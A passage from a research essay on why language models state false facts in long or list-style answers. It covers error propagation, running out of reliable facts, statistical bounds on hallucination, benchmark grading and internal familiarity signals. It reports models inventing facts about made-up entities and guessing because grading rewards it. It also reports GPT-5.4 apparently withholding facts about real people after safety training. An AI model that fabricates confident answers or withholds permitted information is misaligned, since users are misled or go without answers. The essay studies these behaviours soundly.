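Biographies and lists of triples have some dependencies of this kind, but fewer. GPT-5.4's two errors about the Conner House may be an example. Once an answer names Bruce Goff as the architect, the model is more likely to give the location as Norman, where he taught.

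Errors propagate more strongly in repetitive tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum as new words came in. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters.

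In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. They similarly found that changing correct letters in the answer so far to wrong ones made the next letter less likely to be right. The share of errors in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters.

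These results may be consistent with the ones for biographies. Every step of the DNA task applies the same rule, so wrong letters act as bad examples, and language models are good at continuing patterns. In a biography, a false birth date sets no pattern that would lead the model to name the wrong university.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models on requests that each combined five factual questions about a topic. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Accuracy was also higher after a run of right answers (57% after four) than after a run of wrong ones (24% after three).

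Runs of right answers are weak evidence that errors propagate, because they partly reflect how well known the topic is. Half of the 600 topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. The autocorrelation test avoids this problem by subtracting each biography's own error rate.

The models could not choose which facts to state, so the decline from the first fact to the fifth can't have happened simply because they used up their best ones. The questions may have become harder, however, because a language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have begun with the basics. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked each question separately, almost every model did better, which suggests that combining the questions lowers accuracy somewhat.

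Models can also repeat earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports on seven open models that answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation.

More than 75% of the wrong choices in *Pigeonholing* repeated an earlier error. In a long list of facts, this would repeat a false entry rather than add a new one.

### The length of the preceding text

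To test the long-context hypothesis, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life and ranged from 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second part, which was always 200 words on the person's career. Its precision barely changed as the first part got longer, going from 92.50% to 92.26% when the first part covered early life and from 92.49% to 92.79% when it covered personal life.

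However, five hundred words is a short context for a modern model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. That paper studied long inputs, whereas Amit and colleagues studied models' own answers and estimated the effect of length separately from the effect of earlier errors. In the DNA task, length reduced accuracy quickly at first, and 95% of the eventual loss had occurred by about the 67th item.

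Summaries can test facts exhaustion because the model has the source text and doesn't need to remember anything. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last for sources of about 8,000 tokens. Summaries by people and by Mistral 7B, another small model, did not show the same decline. Long answers can therefore get worse for reasons other than a shortage of facts, at least in some small models.

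### Reliable facts running out

Zhao and colleagues' main evidence for exhaustion comes from an experiment that kept the total length fixed. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They pooled the answers so that both versions covered the same topics equally. For every pair of topics they tried, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher with two topics than with one. It was 88.27% versus 86.02% for early life and career, and 85.35% versus 82.49% for early life and personal life.

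The added text is again less precise than the answer as a whole. If the first 200 words on a topic are 88.27% precise and all 400 words are 86.02% precise, the second 200 are about 84% precise. For early life and personal life, the second 200 are about 80% precise. Extending a general biography reduces precision less, presumably because GPT-4o can move on to another part of the person's life, while a narrow topic has fewer well-known facts.

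*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports similar evidence from models that describe pictures. Hallucinations came earlier in the description when the model had less left to describe, either because the researchers had cropped the picture to about a third of its area or because the prompt already contained two sentences about the picture and asked for other details.

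Exhaustion is the best explanation for the GPT-4o results, but the evidence is indirect. The topic experiment measured what happens when GPT-4o writes more about a subject, but not which facts it had learned or how well. Asking for 400 words on somebody's childhood may also encourage padding, even if the model could still recall more true facts. If reliable facts ran out gradually, the text after 200 words should be clearly less precise than the text just before it, but the two are almost equal. Reliable facts may run out almost at once for obscure people and last beyond 500 words for famous ones, a difference that an average over 183 people would hide.

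A model may run out of easily retrieved facts well before it runs out of facts stored in its parameters. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) studied models that can generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of working text, before they answer. With reasoning switched on, the models gave correct answers that they rarely or never produced in up to 100 attempts without it. Some facts are therefore in the parameters but hard to retrieve.

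### Newer and reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and only up to 500 words. The evidence from newer models is less controlled, but it suggests that length is only part of the problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave more detail than its non-reasoning counterpart and had lower precision (38.3% compared with 51.4%), which fits the length effect. But DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also had lower precision than its counterpart, even though it gave less detail.

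More recent models can state more without becoming less accurate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models legal questions and required a source for every claim. When they raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high, it cited 1,073 different sources instead of 734, while the share of hallucinated claims stayed at about 45%. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources with high effort than with no reasoning, and its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Better reasoning may have offset the added risk of error from making more claims.

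Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations increased over three turns of conversation on legal, medical and research questions. They attribute the increase to error propagation, because 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. But most did not reappear, and follow-up questions often ask for finer detail, so exhaustion of the model's reliable knowledge could produce the same increase. In coding conversations, where follow-up questions became narrower, hallucinations decreased.

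Reasoning seems to protect against some kinds of error propagation. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy in the running-sum task even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because the reasoning traces did not refer back to those answers.

Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answered factual questions correctly less often when it recalled a false fact while reasoning. On one set of questions, 41.4% of the final answers were right when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false recalled facts and wrong answers.

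The gap was smaller when Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question. They plotted the accuracy of traces with a false fact against the accuracy of traces without one, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1. Noise could explain some of the difference, because each point may be based on as few as ten traces of either kind, and random error in the horizontal values lowers the slope of a fitted line.

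## Why models invent facts instead of leaving a blank

A model that has run out of reliable facts can avoid errors by stopping. The GPTKB prompt, which BeQu also uses, lets it return an empty list for an unknown subject, but models often write something anyway. The statistics of pretraining partly explain this, and the way developers grade models may explain more of it. Experiments have also found a signal inside the networks for familiar names that can switch off a refusal.

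### A hundred things that do not exist

Giordano and Razniewski measured the problem with the 100 names they made up for BeQu. Some sound real, such as "Gulf of Varennes" and "Valdora Strait", while others are absurd, such as "Milan Flying Public Transport System". None of the three models they tested returned an empty list consistently.

| Model | Names it stated facts about | Triples | Triples per answered name |
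|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

Llama 4 Scout almost never left a blank, but its answers were short. DeepSeek V3.2 left more than half the names blank and wrote an average of 45 triples about each of the rest. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 to 10 for less popular ones. DeepSeek's invented entries were therefore nearly as long as those suggested for very popular subjects, although a few extremely long lists could also produce that average. Some of the names are a little unfair, such as "iPhone 19 Pro", because a model can reasonably infer that Apple would make one.

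*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a larger test of the same kind, in which 57 models were given 200 fabricated species names and allowed to answer "NA". They classified the species anyway in 33.6% of replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. GPT-5 nano also gives little information about things that do exist. On BeQu, it had the highest precision of the 20 models (92.8%), but its recall was only 8.9%.

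### Facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason to expect invented facts from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. In their simplified setting, each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, all of these facts are true, and the trained model writes new documents without a prompt.

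Their argument depends on how much the training documents leave out. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a random document states fact $i$, and let $n$ be the number of training documents. The expected share of training documents whose fact occurs nowhere else in the set is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The probability that the next document states a fact that is in none of the $n$ documents is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

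These are almost equal, because $1-p_i$ is close to 1 for any rare fact. So if 20% of the training documents contain a fact that appears in no other training document, about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that appears in none of them. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The next premise is calibration. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala require that the statements it produces with a given probability also occur in real text with that probability, on average. About 20% of real text states unseen facts, so a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. It can't tell which of those are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The formal bound is

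$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

- $g(H)$ is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model produces a statement from the set $H$ of false ones.
- $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$.
- $\text{Mis}(g,p)$ is the miscalibration. To compute it, group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, average their probabilities in real text within each group, and take half the total absolute difference from the model's own probabilities.
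- $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.
- $\varepsilon$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

Suppose there are a million training documents, 20% of them state a fact that appears only once in the training data, and there are a million false statements for every true one. If the model is perfectly calibrated and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the hallucination rate is at least 20% − 0 − 0.03% − 0.62%, or about 19.3%.

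The model may have memorized every fact that appears only once in its training data, so these aren't necessarily the facts it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many other facts are missing from the data. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for a model to invent titles of books and articles, since most real titles appear many times in a large corpus. Models do invent them, so there must be other causes, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one.

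### Judging statements and generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a more general bound by comparing the tasks of producing valid text and recognizing it. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. A base model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate $\text{err}$ is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

Now take a test in which half the items come from the training distribution $p$, which contains only valid text, and the other half are random members of $E$. Use the model as a classifier by accepting any text with $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

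$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of accepted texts. It measures miscalibration at this one threshold.

The proof is short. Each half of the test contributes half of the misclassification rate, so

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \big(1-p(A)\big) + \frac{|E\cap A|}{|E|}$$

The last term is the share of wrong texts that the classifier accepts. The model gives each of these texts a probability above $1/|E|$, so their total probability is at least that share. The term $1-p(A)$ is the share of real text that the classifier rejects. It exceeds $1-\hat p(A)$, the probability that the model generates a text that the classifier rejects, by at most $\delta$. The wrong texts among these count towards $\text{err}$. The valid ones add at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Adding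 these terms gives the bound.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays needed for 80% of the questions and has never seen the other 20%. For an unseen person, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is below that, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of all items. Because the model is calibrated, the bound for prompted questions gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 guesses about unseen birthdays is right.

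The paper also has a version of the bound based on the share of facts seen only once in training. If that share is 20%, there are 100 million training examples and the model is calibrated, the error rate on birthdays is at least 18.0% with 99% confidence. Some calibrated algorithm can keep it below 20.1%. Kalai and Vempala's earlier formula gives no useful bound here because, with only 364 wrong dates for each right one, its third term is 82% at the same confidence level.

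These rates apply when questions cover topics in the same proportions as the training text, where Einstein comes up constantly. A knowledge-materialization crawl asks about each entity once, so obscure entities make up a much larger share of its questions. Its error rate could therefore be far above 20% even if only 20% of facts appear just once in the training text.

### How far the premises hold

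Many facts in a knowledge base are not arbitrary. A footballer born in Vienna is probably Austrian, so a model can guess nationality better than chance. Some facts also have only a few plausible values. With five equally likely answers instead of 365, the same model would be wrong on 16% of the questions, but $|V|/|E|$ would be 25% and the bound would fall below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* has a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but the bound based on facts seen once is mainly informative about dates, names, titles and other details with many wrong alternatives.

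Kalai and Vempala also assume that unseen statements are equally likely on average. If this assumption covers only whether a statement is true, and not how often it appears in real text, the third term of their formula grows with the number of documents. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this could raise hopes of avoiding hallucination by collecting a large enough corpus. If the assumption covers both, corpus size matters only through the share of facts still missing from the corpus.

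We have good reason to expect base models to be calibrated. The miscalibration $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small rescaling reduces the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change should end up with a small $\delta$. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after further training, which is consistent with this argument. But choosing among four letters is much easier to check than producing facts, and the models that researchers have crawled for facts have all had further training. We can't get the hallucination rate of such a model from the bounds unless we also know its miscalibration.

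A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. If the birthday model answers "I don't know" for every unseen person, it makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, these answers also make the model miscalibrated by 20%, which lowers the bound on its error rate to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, and gives the example of a database and a calculator that answer what they can and otherwise return "I don't know". Adding such replies to the training text would not be enough, because a calibrated base model would still abstain only about as often as the text does.

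A system can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) starts from this observation and studies the trade-off between avoiding hallucinations and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions. In open-ended elicitation, this is the trade-off between precision and recall, and GPT-5 nano's scores on BeQu are close to one end of it.

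The theory also handles lists crudely. It can treat a biography as a single response, but then one false statement makes the whole response an error. If each of 20 facts had an independent 5% chance of being false, about 64% of the lists would count as errors, although 95% of the facts would be true.

### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further to follow instructions and to make fewer false statements, among other aims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models still guess because of how developers then compare them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than abstaining (0). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining,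 but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination. F1 also rewards guessing over abstaining, but less strongly.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the same work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly and so would rank higher on accuracy.

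They then tested whether grading would discourage a simple remedy. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, judged whether their own two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

In the other half of the experiment, the question stated grading rules equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The remedy now beat the ordinary single answer for every model and every penalty.

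Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence models, although they don't train them, because developers use the scores throughout development to choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but their experiment shows only which version of a model would rank higher under a given scoring method. It doesn't show that any developer rejected a remedy for hallucination because it lowered scores, or how much less models would guess under different grading. The incentive is not decisive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy.

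According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions, such as the date of someone's unlisted birthday, have no available answer at any level of intelligence. Improving accuracy therefore won't eliminate hallucinations unless models also abstain from answering those questions.

A harder problem for the argument is that models guess too much even when the question states the penalty. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 their ordinary answers all had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right. Past training may have made the models too willing to guess, or they may be bad at judging how likely they are to be right. In either case, stating the penalty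 isn't enough to make them leave the right number of blanks.

### The signal for a familiar name

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal indication of what it can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

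They then examined the vector that the network computes at the last token of each name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, and compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown entities. In the middle layers, some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four types of entity. The clearest direction for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

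A direction is a vector, so researchers can add a multiple of it to the network's own vector and see what changes. Ferrando and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every time, and it also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the network's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

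They had found these directions in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to refusal. This is encouraging because the network does not have to learn from scratch which names it recognizes.

The signal also affects recall. When the model answers a question about a player, parts of the network called attention heads copy information from the player's name to the place where the answer begins. These heads gave less weight to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced the weight even for known names, while adding the "known" direction increased it.

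### Half-known names

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation with a user, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar entities suppress them. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but made up an answer after Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the familiarity signal.

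This can also go wrong without intervention. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by a particular author, it gave a wrong one. The author's name appeared familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though Claude could not recall a paper. Whether a model recognizes a name is a poor guide to whether it can supply a given fact about that person.

The same weakness may be worse in open-ended elicitation. The GPTKB prompt allows the model to leave a blank for an unknown subject, but not for an unknown spouse or birth date. If a name is familiar enough to prevent a refusal, the model starts a list that may contain dozens of facts, some of which it never learned. This might explain Jorge Cham's invented spouse, but nobody has traced that entry through the network. Made-up names such as "U-Bahn Dresden" might also prevent a refusal because their parts are familiar.

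Ferrando and colleagues' main experiment provides little evidence about such cases, because they discarded every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right. In a separate test of questions the model chose to answer, they found that one direction in the chat version of Gemma 2B was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one wrong and one right answer, this difference would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore has some information about its likely errors that doesn't lead it to refuse. Asking the model directly doesn't solve this either, since Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even for unknown ones.

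A model can also state a false fact about a subject it recognizes. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extended the work beyond English and found features for familiar entities that are shared across several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and interventions on the familiarity features still worked. The features responded to a famous landmark but did not prevent the model from naming the wrong city.

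### How readily a model answers

Besides guessing, uncertain models tend to use more words than an answer needs, for instance by repeating the question or listing several possible answers. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) calls this verbosity compensation. It tested 14 models on five datasets, found the behavior frequently in all of them, and linked it to uncertainty. A model that runs short of facts when asked for triples might similarly add vague or redundant ones, so a long list is not good evidence that the model knows a lot. BeQu did not test this within a single model, but it found no significant correlation between triples per entity and F1 across its 20 models.

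How often a model answers also depends on the subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, and for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to answer questions about people. If so, some of its empty lists result from training to protect privacy or avoid harm, and a researcher who reads those as missing knowledge will underestimate how much the model can recall.

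The number of blanks depends on the settings, even for the same model and entities. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 real entities blank and averaged 11 triples per entity. At high effort, it left 15 blank and averaged 23. Recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. By the formula for marginal precision, about 69% of the added triples were supported, so they are worth having if a false triple does as much harm as a true one does good, but not if it does three times as much harm.

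## Why accuracy differs from one entity to another

The same model with the same settings can write an accurate page about Albert Einstein and a mostly false one about a minor footballer. The two answers may differ in how much the model can recall, how much it writes, and what share of its claims are true. These don't always change together. A model that can recall little about the footballer may write two correct facts, leave the answer blank, or write twenty facts and make most of them up. A benchmark would score these three answers very differently, even though the model's knowledge is the same in each case.

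Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,000 questions for *Head-to-Tail* about films, books, academic work and general topics, and let models answer "unsure". They ranked the entities by popularity, using votes and views where they had them and otherwise the number of facts or works that a database listed. The head is the group of top-ranked entities that together hold a third of all the popularity, the torso is the group with the next third, and the tail is the rest. More than 99.9% of the titles in the film database IMDb are in the tail.

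| Model | Popularity | Questions attempted | Right answers, of all questions | Right answers, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 64% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 53% | 33% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 35% | 19% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 47% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 46% | 13% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 45% | 6% | 14% |

Both models gave fewer than half as many right answers about tail entities as about head entities. GPT-4 also attempted far fewer questions about the tail, so its precision fell by only nine points. Llama 2 attempted nearly as many questions about the tail as about the head, and its precision fell from 35% to 14%. GPT-4's precision alone therefore understates how much popularity affected its number of right answers.

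### Facts that a model has rarely read

Training on a text that states a fact adjusts the model's parameters slightly towards predicting that fact. A fact that few texts mention gets few such adjustments, and training on other text can undo them.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect by counting the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the 300 documents they sampled contained enough information to answer the question.

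Kandpal and colleagues found good evidence that models are less accurate on rare facts because fewer training documents cover them, rather than because the questions are harder. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rarest facts, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had had few, because the first model was already bad at them.

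Accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used 14,000 questions and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. Models were much better at naming the directors of popular films than of obscure ones. Their accuracy at naming an entity's country was high and showed no trend with popularity, apparently because they could often guess the country from the entity's name. A list of triples about an obscure entity may therefore include correct facts that the model never learned. Guessable facts are common in these lists. Ghosh and colleagues counted 1.9 million country triples and 1.2 million nationality triples in GPTKB v1.5.

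How often a fact appears in training also affects how many parameters it takes to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people with randomly chosen attributes. A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one. At those rates, a birth date takes up about eight parameters after 1,000 exposures and about sixteen after 100.

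Real training text also contains a lot of material with no useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text "junk", the model's capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than it was with 100 exposures and no junk. When they put a special marker in front of the useful text, similar to the name of a reliable website, the drop at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A fact's source may therefore matter as well as how often it appears, and popular entities are more likely to be in sources such as Wikipedia.

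Frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model knows a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and forgot between training checkpoints. The models learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times between two checkpoints, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

### How far larger models reach

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Current models are much larger, and entities have to be more obscure before their accuracy drops.

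Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. This is closer to open-ended elicitation than a single question is, because the model chooses what to list. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether its details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

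$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of publications on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. A model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many publications, since $10^{0.46/1.48} \approx 2$.

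The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, and model size accounts for most of that. Publication counts also only approximate what was in the models' training data. Another likely cause of the low score on the obscure topic is that ten references are nearly a third of its 32 publications, so a model would quickly run out of ones it could recall.

Larger models gave real references to less famous work. The real references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients above give 33 trillion, and both figures are far above the model sizes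 used in the fit.

Newer training methods don't seem to make up for smaller size in recalling facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on questions from seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, the score rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Once Li allowed for size, a model's release date made no detectable difference. Li argues that better methods can make reasoning more compact, but that nobody can derive the founding year of a small museum from other facts, so a model has to store it. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

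### Stored facts that don't come to mind

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test the common assumption that a model that gives a wrong answer about an obscure entity never learned the fact. The paper counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions correctly. Two of those questions asked for the fact in reverse, for example which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

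GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. The gap between popular and rare facts was 5 points for storage and 21 for recall. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

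The contrast comes partly from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one success but counted as known only after four. If the four answers were independent, success rates of 96% and 89% on single questions would produce almost the same 21-point gap. The answers are surely not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect of the definitions, but the true difference between storage and recall is probably smaller than the figures of 5 and 21 suggest.

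These results fit with Li's. Even the subject of a little-viewed Wikipedia page is well documented compared with a researcher who has 20 citations, so frontier models may have stored nearly everything on the page and little about the researcher. For facts on Wikipedia, low popularity now seems to hinder recall more than storage. This could especially reduce accuracy on open-ended requests, where the prompt contains only a name, although Calderon and colleagues did not test these.

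### Popularity in open-ended answers

Giordano and Razniewski divided the BeQu entities into three groups by popularity, measured by number of Wikidata statements, and sampled 200 entities from each. The least popular group makes up 62% of the benchmark's entities, the middle group 33% and the most popular 5%.

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
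| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 produces many more of the reference facts for popular entities, while its precision hardly changes. DeepSeek V3.2 improves on both measures, but almost entirely for the most popular 5% of entities. Llama 4 Scout's differences are small enough that they could be sampling error. Its lists average only about six triples in the main BeQu test, so even if it could produce more correct facts about a famous entity, the list would have little room for them. The short lists don't explain why its precision on famous entities is only 54%.

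BeQu includes only entities with a substantial Wikipedia article, so the comparison leaves out the most obscure entities. Recall may also rise with popularity for reasons other than knowledge. The prompt suggests longer lists for popular subjects, and a longer list covers more of the reference facts. Web searches for an obscure name probably also return more irrelevant pages, which would add reference facts that no model should state.

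Models that keep writing lose precision on rarer people. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B had substantially lower precision on FActScore biographies of rare and very rare people than on those of frequently mentioned people.

The number of facts a model states can also change while its stored knowledge presumably stays about the same. Giordano and Razniewski tested successive OpenAI models on 200 entities and measured an F1 of 0.165 for GPT-5, 0.417 for GPT-5.1 and 0.234 for GPT-5.2. Precision stayed between 75% and 88% across the whole family, and most of the change was in recall. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained that much knowledge and lost it again within two releases. More likely, GPT-5.2 output a smaller share of the facts it had stored than GPT-5.1 did.

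### Domains, and silence about people

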